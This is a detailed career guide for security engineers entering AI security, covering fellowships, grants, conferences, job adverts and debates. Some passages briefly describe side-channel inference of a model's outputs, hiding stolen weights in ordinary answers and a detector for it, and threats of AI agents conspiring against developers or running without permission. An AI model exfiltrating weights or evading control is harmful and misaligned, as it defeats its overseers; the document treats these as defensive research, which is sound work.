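Anthropic's fellowship is a four-month research job at 40 hours a week. It pays $3,850 a week in the US (about $67,000 in total), £2,310 in the UK or C$4,300 in Canada. Each fellow also has a computing budget of about $15,000 a month.

Applicants for Anthropic's fellowship must be fluent in Python and have a strong technical background. It helps to have experience finding software flaws or testing systems by attacking them. Anthropic selects fellows through references, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows must live in the US, the UK or Canada during the programme and already have the right to work there, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them.

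In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic sought AI Security Fellows to "accelerate defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure". This work applies AI to cyber defence rather than protecting AI developers, so the title could be misleading. Fellows also mostly use outside resources, such as open-source models and public APIs, so they are unlikely to learn how Anthropic protects its own clusters.

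A copy of Anthropic's posting lists a past project in which Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian used AI agents to find $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. In another, Chloe Loughridge and colleagues built software for testing whether safeguards can restrain a misbehaving model. Anthropic's latest programme announcement also describes a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreak from only a few examples, which became a key part of the company's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse.

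Some projects may come closer to protecting weights. Possible mentors include Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the 2024 extraction attack on OpenAI's models. Fellows choose from ideas that mentors propose, so an applicant who wants to work on model theft should ask whether any mentor plans to supervise it.

The most recent round of applications to the Anthropic Fellows Program was for a January 2027 start. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, still lists a security track and recommends the programme especially to students about to graduate. A mid-career engineer would be competing with these students for the same stipend.

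### MATS and SPAR

MATS's *Systems Security* describes a research track that covers model weights, accelerator clusters, secure enclaves and hardware supply chains. MATS separates this from research on jailbreaks. It wants people with deep knowledge of at least one field, such as security engineering, cryptography, low-level software or chips, and prefers but doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. Strong candidates have come from company security teams, chip design and government security work.

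The autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows get $5,000 and an $8,000 computing budget each month, plus housing, meals and travel. Applicants choose a track, then apply to individual mentors' projects, with further tests and interviews during the process. Some fellows can continue after December.

One group of fellows works with the SL5 Task Force on its prototype data centre. They may be able to join company meetings and work from its offices at least one day a week. This project is probably the closest on offer to a security engineer's job at an AI developer, because fellows have to make separate protections work together in one building.

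Another group studies how information leaks from data-centre hardware. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes an earlier version of the project, led by the head of a non-profit that researches security for AI data centres. Fellows attach an oscilloscope to an accelerator's power supply and hold an electromagnetic probe near the chip. They record the signals while the chip runs a mixture-of-experts model, then try to work out which parts of the model were active and use that to guess which words it produced.

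Applicants to that project needed to have trained or fine-tuned a small language model, even if only by following a guide. They also needed some basic knowledge of electronics and experience writing a research paper. The track as a whole doesn't require machine learning, but individual mentors may. For a related project, MATS listed data-centre management and embedded systems for cars or aircraft among the relevant backgrounds, so some engineers could apply without AI experience.

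At least one MATS fellow has published work on stopping weight theft. An intruder who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. The published defence is a detector that checks whether the model would really have produced those answers. MATS describes a test on a 30-billion-parameter model in which the detector cut the information an attacker could get out to under 0.5%, with one false alarm in 10,000. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200, so copying out a trillion-parameter model at 1 Mb/s would take over a century instead of 185 days.

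80,000 Hours suggests MATS for people early in their careers and Anthropic's fellowship for experienced professionals. The MATS track is the better match for someone who already knows hardware or infrastructure and wants to protect model weights.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a way to try similar work that takes less time. Participants, who range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, work remotely with a mentor for three months. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says they can work 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May and had more than 130 projects, about 21 of them on security, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*.

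SPAR's project list includes at least three projects on securing model weights. Participants could help write the SL5 standard, test an isolated system for running frontier models, or work with Kulp to study leaks from accelerators. A project on international agreements examined limits on how fast a group of chips can communicate with the outside world. This method would be familiar to engineers who have capped outgoing data to slow a theft.

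80,000 Hours also recommends the ERA Fellowship for studying a particular security problem. ERA's list of past work includes papers on who should have access to models and how to verify international agreements, so the fellowship looks more useful for policy than for defending a developer's systems. BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course, which 80,000 Hours also suggests, is a general introduction to AI for people who want context before choosing a specialty.

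### What is known about results

AI Security Bootcamp and Heron appear to have published no figures on how many people finished their programmes, what they produced or where they went to work. SPAR ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend, but it doesn't appear to report results for its security projects separately.

Anthropic's published results cover all its fellows, not just those in security. According to its first security posting, over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. A later posting attributed the 80% to a single early cohort and put offers at 25–50%. According to the latest announcement, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic.

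The lower percentages don't necessarily mean the programme got worse. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, so one more paper would have raised the share by 7 to 10 percentage points. "Received an offer" and "joined" are also different measures. More importantly for a security engineer, none of these figures measures how many security fellows found work protecting an AI developer.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on a survey answered by 72 alumni, or 46% of the roughly 157 from the first four MATS programmes. Of the respondents, 78% (about 56 people) were working on AI alignment or control, including independent researchers. Because the other alumni did not reply, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did such work, to 90%, if they all did.

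MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That figure combines two fields that need very different skills, and most of those alumni attended before the current Systems Security track began. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 responses and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. It treats respondents' views on how much MATS helped them as subjective, not as a controlled estimate.

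Even complete placement figures wouldn't show that a course caused the moves. Organisers try to pick applicants likely to succeed, and all applicants have already shown an interest in changing fields. An experienced Microsoft engineer who passed the Singapore course's selection might have found a job at an AI developer without attending.

Anthropic's figures are also harder to interpret because its fellowship doubles as a four-month trial, which lets the company find out whom it wants to hire even if the fellows learn very little. Placement counts can also miss real benefits. A participant who went back to the same job at Meta, which trains its own AI models, could improve a developer's security without counting as a career move.

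Organisers could learn more by comparing participants with people they narrowly rejected. If half the participants moved into the field within a year, but so did 40% of the nearest rejected applicants, most of the moves would probably have happened anyway. MATS is well placed to try this because in summer 2026 it began reviewing applications centrally instead of leaving each mentor to do it. Consistent scores would make it easier to find applicants just above and below the cut-off.

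A lottery among equally qualified applicants would make the comparison fairer still, but one small course couldn't show whether the training helped people enter the field. For example, a bootcamp might choose 12 of 24 applicants at random and find that six participants later moved into the field, compared with three of those turned away. Even if the course made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five. Organisers would need to pool results from several cohorts and ask everyone the same questions, including the applicants they turned away.

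### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who can enter | Time | Pay and costs | Share of work on protecting developers | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | Security staff with five years' experience | 7 days, plus preparation | Free teaching and accommodation | About half | None |
| Heron fellowship, applications to January 2026 | Experienced security or cryptography specialists | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week, remote | $1,000–$2,000 a stage | Depends on the project | None |
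| Anthropic AI Security Fellows, January 2027 | Python programmers with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | 4 months, 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week in the autumn 2026 posting | Small | Papers and hiring, all tracks combined |
| MATS Systems Security, autumn 2026 | Specialists in security, hardware or infrastructure | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Large | Alumni surveys, all tracks combined |
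| SPAR, spring 2026 | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week, remote | No stipend advertised | A few projects out of more than 130 | None for security |

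## Career grants, advice and events

A security engineer who wants time to study or look for work, without joining a fixed programme, can apply for a transition grant, which is philanthropic funding for living costs and training over a limited period. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses on AI, both offer them. Their grants cover a much wider field than security, and neither funder appears to have published a list of the security professionals it has paid.

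### How a transition grant works

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a programme for people in any country who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI or engineered diseases. The programme pays for independent study, professional certifications, degrees, unpaid internships and time spent exploring a new career. *Updates to Open Phil’s career development and transition* explains that the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, widened the programme to include people later in their careers. In July 2026 the programme was accepting applications until further notice.

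Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget and a CV. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks and sometimes interviews applicants by video. For a few weeks starting in May 2026, it evaluated applications jointly with BlueDot but kept the final decision.

Reviewers look for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks and can explain how their plan would help reduce them. They also ask whether the money would make a difference, and may turn down a strong applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. A bank's security engineer could find both criteria hard to meet, since they may have no history of writing about AI and may have savings.

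One of Coefficient Giving's examples is a software engineer new to security who studies for three months to gain security certifications. An experienced security engineer probably has these certifications already, and would do better to ask for time to practise on accelerator networks or small open-weight models.

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a typical grant size. Mathieu Putz, then on the programme's team, wrote that the grants are one-off by default and that most last less than a year, with PhDs the main exception. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* gives only the total for 2022 to 2024, $6,725,013.

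None of the four grant recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles came from security. The closest is Alexandra Souly, who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and she later joined the UK AI Security Institute and worked on the 2025 study of poisoned training documents. Her move from cloud engineering to research that matters to an AI developer's security took a degree and an internship, a longer route than most mid-career security staff would want.

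BlueDot is more open about amounts. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, and by November 2026 it had awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. The application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, without even a part-time job, and send weekly updates. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already started the transition, though strong work in another field can count. Applicants can qualify even if they could make the move without the grant, so the engineer with savings has a better chance here than at Coefficient Giving.

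BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offer smaller sums of up to $20,000, with decisions in about five days. The average across 1,359 grants is about $3,200. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India and China.

### Three months without pay

Suppose a mid-career engineer who earns $180,000 a year takes three months of unpaid leave to learn about AI infrastructure. The engineer gives up $45,000 before tax, or about $3,460 a week. The grant figures come from BlueDot.

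| Source of money | What the engineer receives | Pay still lost |
|---|---|---|
| Average Rapid Grant | $3,200 | $41,800 |
| Largest Rapid Grant | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Career Transition Grant, if BlueDot agrees to match the salary | $45,000 | None |

An average Rapid Grant would replace less than a week's pay, so it suits a conference trip or a few evenings of rented computing better than a career break. A Career Transition Grant could cover everything, but BlueDot bases the amount on the applicant's plan and needs, and may offer less than a technology company's salary. Anthropic's fellowship would pay about $50,000 for the same 13 weeks.

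The table leaves out the pension contributions, health insurance and company shares that the engineer would have earned. It also assumes the engineer can return to the old job. If the engineer resigns and takes two more months to find work, that costs another $30,000, unless the grant budget allowed for the delay. Someone who finds a full-time job early has to return the remaining grant money. BlueDot calls the payment a fellowship grant, not wages, and leaves recipients to find out what tax they owe.

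Resigning in the hope of a second grant would be risky, because a funder's priorities can change and career moves often take longer than planned. Putz replied to concerns about renewal that recipients know the grants are one-off, and he guessed that most find paid positions in under a year. He was giving his impression from inside the programme and wasn't writing about security. An engineer who can't afford a gap can negotiate for a longer grant before resigning, or study part-time while still employed.

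### Money for people who build something

Some security professionals may be more useful by running a course, or by founding an organisation that builds tools for AI developers, than by joining a developer. Chaver argues that few organisations other than the developers turn policy researchers' proposals into working technology. She suggests several forms such an organisation could take, including a non-profit that publishes its designs, a consultancy that builds prototypes to order, and a start-up that sells security products.

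The right form depends on who would pay for the result. Chaver warns that what the market demands now can be far from what SL5 would require. A start-up could sell better monitoring to a developer this year, but developing a shielded server rack that nobody has to use until 2029 may require a grant. 80,000 Hours expects commercial demand to grow as the leading companies expand and new security policies take effect.

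Founders can choose between several schemes:

- **Seed Grants.** BlueDot's *Grants* include $20,000 to $200,000 for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation. It has made 19 of these, averaging about $79,000.
- **Navigators Incubator.** Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is a leadership programme for people who want to solve neglected problems in catastrophic risk. Its first cohort focuses on AI security, which makes it the scheme most clearly meant for this field.
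- **Project Tailwind.** Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations of many kinds.
- **Other backers.** 80,000 Hours also points founders to Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures.

Chaver also recommended Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, but its deadline was 25 January 2026, so founders reading her advice now should start with the schemes above.

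People who want to teach can apply to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which pays for courses, events, discussion groups and career advice, but is not mainly for research. Its listed areas that training programmes may have neglected include information security for frontier models, and one hypothetical project is an online course for software engineers who want to improve that security. The programme was still open in August 2026, and most decisions take up to three months.

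The average grant under this programme is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers. That would pay for nearly five of BlueDot's average transition grants. If each of those grants causes one career move that wouldn't otherwise have happened, a course with a $300,000 budget has to cause at least five to do better than paying individuals. Nobody knows how many such moves either kind of grant causes among security professionals, so a funder comparing the two is mostly guessing.

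### Advice from Heron and 80,000 Hours

Career advice costs an engineer less than a career break and is a good place to start. Chaver sends people with security experience to Heron because Heron specialises in information-security careers. Its advisers should need less explanation of what a firmware reviewer or incident responder does, and should be better able to judge which of an engineer's skills are scarce. Heron also runs its own fellowship, so an applicant could ask how that compares with applying for a job straight away.

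80,000 Hours covers many careers besides security. Its advisers can help someone compare options and meet people in the field, and it says they may be able to help with finding a job or funding. Its job board includes AI security vacancies. 80,000 Hours suits someone still deciding between protecting model weights, restraining misaligned AI systems and working on policy.

Advisers can introduce an engineer to someone at an AI developer, but they don't decide whom the developer interviews or hires, and they can't award grants from Coefficient Giving or BlueDot. An engineer can get more from a call by bringing a specific question, such as whether a year of running a Kubernetes cluster would count as infrastructure experience for a particular vacancy.

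### The AI Security Forum

80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small field whose organisations often write papers together and even share offices, so a newcomer can meet many of its members at a few events. It recommends two conferences, FMxAI and the AI Security Forum.

The AI Security Forum held a one-day meeting for about 200 people in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, alongside DEF CON, a large annual gathering of hackers and security researchers. People had to apply to attend. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and ERA ran the meeting. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, co-sponsored the dinner, and the charity Hack Club handles the forum's finances.

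In the morning, Nevo reviewed the past year in AI security, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, spoke about reaching the company's ASL-3 standard. The 19 afternoon sessions were split between four themes:

| Theme | Sessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI infrastructure | 6 | Mapping the weak points of a giant cluster from satellite images, drone footage and utility diagrams |
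| AI for defence | 6 | Handling AI agents that might conspire against their developer |
| Attack skills and testing | 5 | Building tests of how well AI agents can hack |
| Hardware for verification | 2 | Adding ways to check how people use AI chips |

Someone who wanted to protect model weights could have attended five of the six infrastructure sessions. The sixth, in which players took the roles of AI labs, governments and state actors, clashed with two others. The five included a talk on hardware suppliers and one on using zero-knowledge proofs to prevent the theft or sabotage of weights. These proofs let a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

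Half an hour is too short to learn a technique, but the schedule also had breaks, a demonstration fair and an evening of dinner and drinks, where an engineer could ask Clinton's colleagues what their team lacked. That is hard to find out from a job advertisement.

The forum's Washington meetings are more about policy. According to the AI Security Forum, about 150 people from AI developers, Nvidia and government departments attended the first, in 2025, and members of Congress spoke. It had workshops on securing model weights, protecting AI hardware, and cooperation between companies and government. The organisers planned the second for 18 June 2026 and added threat intelligence sharing to the topics. This kind of meeting would suit someone from defence or intelligence who already knows how agencies work and wants to meet the companies. A cloud engineer would probably have found Las Vegas more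 useful.

Engineers can also meet developers' staff by working with them on the SL5 Task Force. Its participants draft requirements and argue about whether a developer could meet them, and Chaver praises it for consulting both national security specialists and AI companies. Months of this work give an engineer something to show an employer and let the employer see how the engineer handles disagreement, which a day at a conference rarely does. However, the task force needs people who can already contribute, while a newcomer can learn from a conference without preparing.

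### Few funders and little follow-up

These schemes mostly reach people who are already interested. An application-based forum held alongside a hacker convention won't attract a payments engineer who has never heard of model weights. Grants have a similar bias. BlueDot says that its course participants and active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to receive a Rapid Grant, though taking a course isn't required. Coefficient Giving's programme for courses and events partly addresses this problem by favouring events that bring new audiences into the discussion.

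Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, where Chaver also works. Besides its own grants and incubator, it has funded BlueDot's courses and MATS, and it supported the first AI Security Bootcamp. If it lost interest in security, several routes into the field could shrink at once. Its reviewers' judgement also affects more decisions than an applicant might realise. For example, someone who applied to both Coefficient Giving and BlueDot during the joint evaluation in 2026 might not have received two independent opinions.

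Other funders of AI security work include ARIA, a British government research agency, and Longview Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours. AI developers can also pay for training themselves, and engineers they hire directly don't need a grant. Coefficient Giving sets no maximum number of transition grants and says it will fund every application that meets its standard. Applicants therefore don't compete for a fixed number of places, though one organisation still sets the standard for these grants.

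There is little evidence of what the grants achieve. Coefficient Giving's four profiles are success stories that it chose. The most informative is about Bryce Cai, who moved from a computational biology start-up to testing AI systems for biological risks. He estimated that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. If that is typical, the grants mostly speed up moves that would have happened anyway. A few months might still matter to a developer that needs a hardware specialist before the next chip design is final.

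Coefficient Giving says it judged career-advice and fellowship programmes in another funding round by how many valuable career moves they could produce for their cost. That is the right measure, but Coefficient Giving was forecasting the results before the money was spent, and the round covered causes as far from security as animal welfare. BlueDot collects a report at the end of each transition grant and may follow up later. It could publish how many recipients came from security, what jobs they held a year later, and the same figures for applicants it narrowly rejected.

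## Applying directly, training first or working outside the developers

An experienced security engineer who wants to protect an AI developer should usually apply before spending months on training, because the developers ask for far more security experience than knowledge of AI in their job adverts. An application takes a few evenings, and someone who gets rejected can still train, or work for a research institute, start-up or standards group.

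### What employers ask for

A web search for security jobs at AI developers and similar employers produced the eleven vacancies compared below. Six are at OpenAI, four are at Anthropic and none are at Google DeepMind. The eleventh, found on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, is at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

Three of the OpenAI jobs are about clusters. The *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* does work that includes encrypting checkpoints and isolating networks. The *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* must be able to run login, encryption-key and network-access systems on an enormous scale. The *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* makes sure that new servers are trustworthy before they run any work.

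Four jobs are for hardware specialists. Two at OpenAI, *Hardware Platform Security Architect* and *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware*, involve securing chips and servers while engineers are still designing them. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* involves building secure start-up and attestation systems, and its *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) involves finding flaws in them.

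The last three developer jobs are closer to enterprise security. One deals with employees who misuse their access (OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*), another with laptops and accounts (Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security*, 2026), and the third with flaws in the company's own software (Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer*, 2025).

| Vacancy | Experience | Main background | AI or machine learning | Location | Salary |
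|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Infrastructure Security | No number | Cloud platforms, data centres, containers | No requirement | Three US cities or US remote | $266,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Principal Engineer | No number | Very large online systems, cloud security | Skill in using AI models for security | Three US cities or US remote | $401,000–$510,000 |
| OpenAI, Host Assurance | No number | Keys, machine identity, firmware or attestation | No requirement | San Francisco or Seattle | $266,000–$445,000 |
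| OpenAI, Hardware Platform | 10+ years | Hardware security | No requirement | US remote | $293,000–$490,000 |
| OpenAI, First Party Hardware | 7+ years | Hardware or embedded security | None in the summary | San Francisco | $266,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Insider Threat | 5+ years | Detection and response, or insider risk | Adapting familiar methods to AI infrastructure | Three US cities or US remote | $266,000–$385,000 |
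| Anthropic, Application Security | 7+ years preferred | Application and cloud security | Securing AI agents or similar systems preferred | Three US cities, partly remote | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Anthropic, Corporate Security | No number | Device and identity security | Building AI-assisted security tools preferred | Four US cities | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Anthropic, Offensive Hardware | 8+ years preferred | Finding flaws in firmware and other low-level systems | Securing AI infrastructure preferred | Three US cities | $320,000–$405,000 |
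| Anthropic, Platform Hardware | 8+ years preferred | Firmware, secure start-up, attestation | Securing AI infrastructure preferred | Three US cities | $405,000 |
| Apollo Research, AI Security Researcher | Not given | Attacking and fixing software and AI agents' access | Not given | London or San Francisco | £144,000–£189,000 or $214,000–$280,000 |

Neither developer requires applicants to have trained a model. Anthropic prefers applicants with some AI experience for all four of its jobs, but encourages people who don't meet every qualification to apply. Some employers want a little more. For example, one employer advertising for an Application Security Engineer on an investor's job board asks for familiarity with data poisoning and model extraction.

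The First Party Hardware and Apollo rows come from job boards' summaries, which may leave out requirements. The other nine adverts don't mention a security clearance. For a different job investigating threats, Anthropic lists an active Top Secret clearance as something strong candidates may have. Anthropic has also advertised for an insider risk investigator with experience of both human and technical investigations, a role that would suit some people from fraud or counterintelligence teams.

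The typical salary range at the two developers has a midpoint of about $363,000, not counting any company shares. Apollo's midpoint in San Francisco is $247,000, about a third less.

Eleven adverts can't show how common these requirements are across the industry. Adverts describe what a company hopes for, not how many people apply or whom it hires. Anthropic first published its application security advert in January 2025 and was still updating it in August 2026. That could mean the job is hard to fill, or that the company uses one advert to hire several people.

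### How the advice changed

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted people who already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to learn security. Their best guess, in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, was that newcomers should train in a strong team at a company like Google, or perhaps at an agency like the NSA, and then move into work on AI or biological risks.

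They estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks needed about 3 to 15 security experts at the time. They thought demand would probably exceed 25 within ten years and could plausibly exceed 75. Because jobs were so few, they suggested switching only to people who could accept not finding a relevant one for a couple of years.

Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018, without success. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge them easily. One reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than other hiring. But Open Philanthropy needed someone who could work out how a state might attack an unusual organisation, a rarer skill than configuring servers.

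In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* recommended the field more strongly. Staff at AI companies had said that security jobs were important but hard to fill. Conventional security work was also a good fallback, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected jobs for information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

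By 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling experienced security professionals to start applying immediately, because they "might get hired faster than you'd expect". It gives no figures on how many succeed, but developers now advertise for people who are already security experts, which is consistent with the advice. In 2019, the main task was to train people worried about AI to become security experts.

Training first still makes sense for people early in their careers, since the least experience listed in the table is five years. 80,000 Hours suggests that they quickly become expert in one narrow area, such as a single method of hardware verification, or join a leading research group. Training first also makes sense for people changing specialty. For example, a cloud engineer who wants to work on firmware would do better to get firmware experience at their current employer than to rely on a general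 AI course.

### How many people do this work

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the most neglected parts of AI security. She puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60, which implies that they spend a third to half of their time on this work on average. She listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each worked on relevant projects.

| Problem on her shortlist | Estimated contributors |
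|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and techniques | 30–40 |
| Preventing sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use models and chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres compute | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers that may not be trustworthy | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping models that run without permission | 1–5 |

These ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, so 120 is near the middle. By comparison, Chaver counts 150 to 200 people working to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. She says she probably missed independent and unpublished research. That could be a large omission, because developers keep much of their security work secret. She also counted only work relevant to existential risk, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of developers' ordinary security teams.

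Developers can also find security staff among their existing employees. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, more than Chaver's estimate for the whole shortlist. OpenAI reportedly made a similar transfer that month. These engineers already know the company's systems and can start within days, but many will have little practice at thinking like an attacker.

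These transfers probably leave outsiders with more competition for straightforward engineering jobs and more demand for people who can lead. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people, which makes management experience especially useful. Employees of large technology companies can also try security by transferring internally. One reader of the 2019 post responded by applying for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

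Chaver thinks people who can write standards, or persuade companies and governments to adopt them, are the scarcest, besides engineers with cloud, national security or machine-learning infrastructure experience. She also sees a need for founders, academic security researchers and specialists in formal methods.

### Work outside the developers

Chaver describes a chain in which a research institute defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and sales, standards or regulation get companies to use it. Research can influence developers' policies. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to RAND's report on model weights in their safety policies. The think tank IAPS promoted a way to verify where AI chips are. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI action plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

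Research institutes suit security specialists who can explain technical problems to policymakers. The same Effective Altruism board that listed Apollo's vacancy also advertised a position at RAND for an AI Security Resident, who could work remotely or from any of five US cities. Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute are another option, though 80,000 Hours says they pay less.

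AI developers' security teams concentrate on urgent problems, so outside groups can work on hardware or software that nobody will need for several years. Chaver's examples of such groups include the start-up Irregular and the consultancy Amodo Design.

Standards groups need engineers too, because few technical standards for AI security are ready to go into law. An engineer who has had to satisfy auditors would know whether a proposed rule is specific enough to check.

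The main drawback of all this work is distance from the systems it is meant to protect. An engineer at a start-up may never see a developer's cluster, and could spend a year on a tool that developers won't install because it slows training too much. 80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues at small organisations may have no security experience, so newcomers have to set their own direction and may get little useful feedback.

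### Does an employee's motive matter?

Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that people who already worried about catastrophic risks would be better hires than equally skilled people who didn't. They expected such people to pay more attention to state attackers and to accept unusual jobs that did little for a conventional career.

Anthropic takes a milder position. "Care for Anthropic's mission" is a minimum qualification for its corporate security job. Applicants for its Platform Hardware Security job have to explain why they want to work there, and Anthropic says on the form that it values this answer highly and that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. OpenAI wants its insider-threat engineer to be motivated by "securing transformative technology", a motivation that an applicant could honestly claim without expecting a catastrophe.

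The case against a stricter requirement is that it would exclude many of the experienced people developers struggle to hire, and that a well-configured network works the same whatever its engineer believes. Strong concern about AI doesn't guarantee loyalty either. An employee who comes to think the company is endangering the world may have more reason to leak its secrets than someone who sees the work as an ordinary job.

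Motive probably matters most for researchers and founders, because they choose their own problems and could easily end up working on whatever sells. For most engineering jobs, it should be enough that the applicant takes state attackers seriously, which an interviewer can test by asking them to plan a defence against one.

### Could better security speed up a race?

Someone who fears advanced AI may hesitate to help a company build it. Good security protects a developer's lead and reassures its customers and investors, which could help it build more dangerous models sooner. Chaver accepts that better security might also concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike, for instance if a rival government can no longer steal a model and attacks the data centre instead.

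The main reply, from Zabel and Muehlhauser, is that theft would make a race worse. It could let less careful people get the technology and leave everyone less time for safety research. A developer that was ahead might also spend longer on testing if it were confident that nobody would steal its model in the meantime.

That reply depends on the developer using its extra time for testing, and competition may push it to release the model anyway. The reply is a good argument for preventing theft but a weaker one for joining any particular company. People who want to prevent theft but don't trust the developers can work for a government or a standards group, though their work may still help the developers. People who join a developer could decide beforehand what would make them leave, because that gets harder to judge once a large salary depends on it.

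Another objection is that a superintelligent system would evade any defence, so people should instead work on making AI systems safe in themselves. Chaver calls this reasonable, but replies that security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved that problem. Security also protects against human thieves, whatever happens with superintelligence.

### Will AI systems do the work instead?

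AI already does much of the routine work on Anthropic's application security team. According to Anthropic, Claude leads code analysis, drafts fixes and does the first sorting of outside bug reports. Engineers provide "the judgment layer", which means deciding what matters, reasoning about whole systems and building tools for work that Claude can't yet do.

In May 2026, ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them who use AI at work. AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year according to 56%, while 12% said it had increased the need. But AI had also created work, with 63% spending more time checking its output and 65% spending more time deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations. On hands-on tasks, 35% were spending less time and 32% more.

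Most respondents (62%) didn't think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, although ISC2 sells certifications and so has a commercial interest in that answer. The survey also measured opinions rather than jobs, left out people who don't use AI, and wasn't about AI developers. It is better evidence of how security work is changing than of how many people AI developers will need in three years.

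People who hope to learn the job by doing routine tasks are most at risk from automation. Experienced engineers are safer for now, particularly in work that involves inspecting equipment, negotiating with suppliers or persuading researchers to accept a restriction. Developers also still need people to approve AI agents' access. But models are improving quickly, so someone planning a two-year course should ask which of its skills an AI system will have by the end.

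### Two illustrative moves

Suppose a cloud security engineer in Seattle earns $180,000 a year and has spent eight years protecting Kubernetes clusters. They apply for OpenAI's infrastructure security job and spend a few evenings learning how training runs save checkpoints and why a 4-bit copy of a model is worth stealing. Even the bottom of OpenAI's pay range would raise their salary by $86,000.

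If the engineer took three months of unpaid leave to study first, but would have got the job anyway, they would lose $66,500 in salary. Applying directly takes a few days of interviews and might mean giving up some unvested shares at the old employer. If several companies turn the engineer down for the same reason, a short course or project on that subject would be a sensible next step.

After twelve years of securing phones, a chip-security specialist in Cambridge, England, has enough experience for all four hardware jobs in the table. But all four are in the US, and the specialist can't leave the UK. The only fully remote hardware job is for people in the US.

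The specialist could instead join a hardware consultancy and build a prototype tamper sensor for accelerators. If this cut their salary from £130,000 to £100,000, they would give up £60,000 over two years, and it's possible that no chip maker would ever adopt the design. Spending evenings helping the SL5 Task Force review its hardware requirements would be a cheaper way to start. The specialist should first check their current employment contract, which may forbid outside work or give the employer ownership of related inventions.
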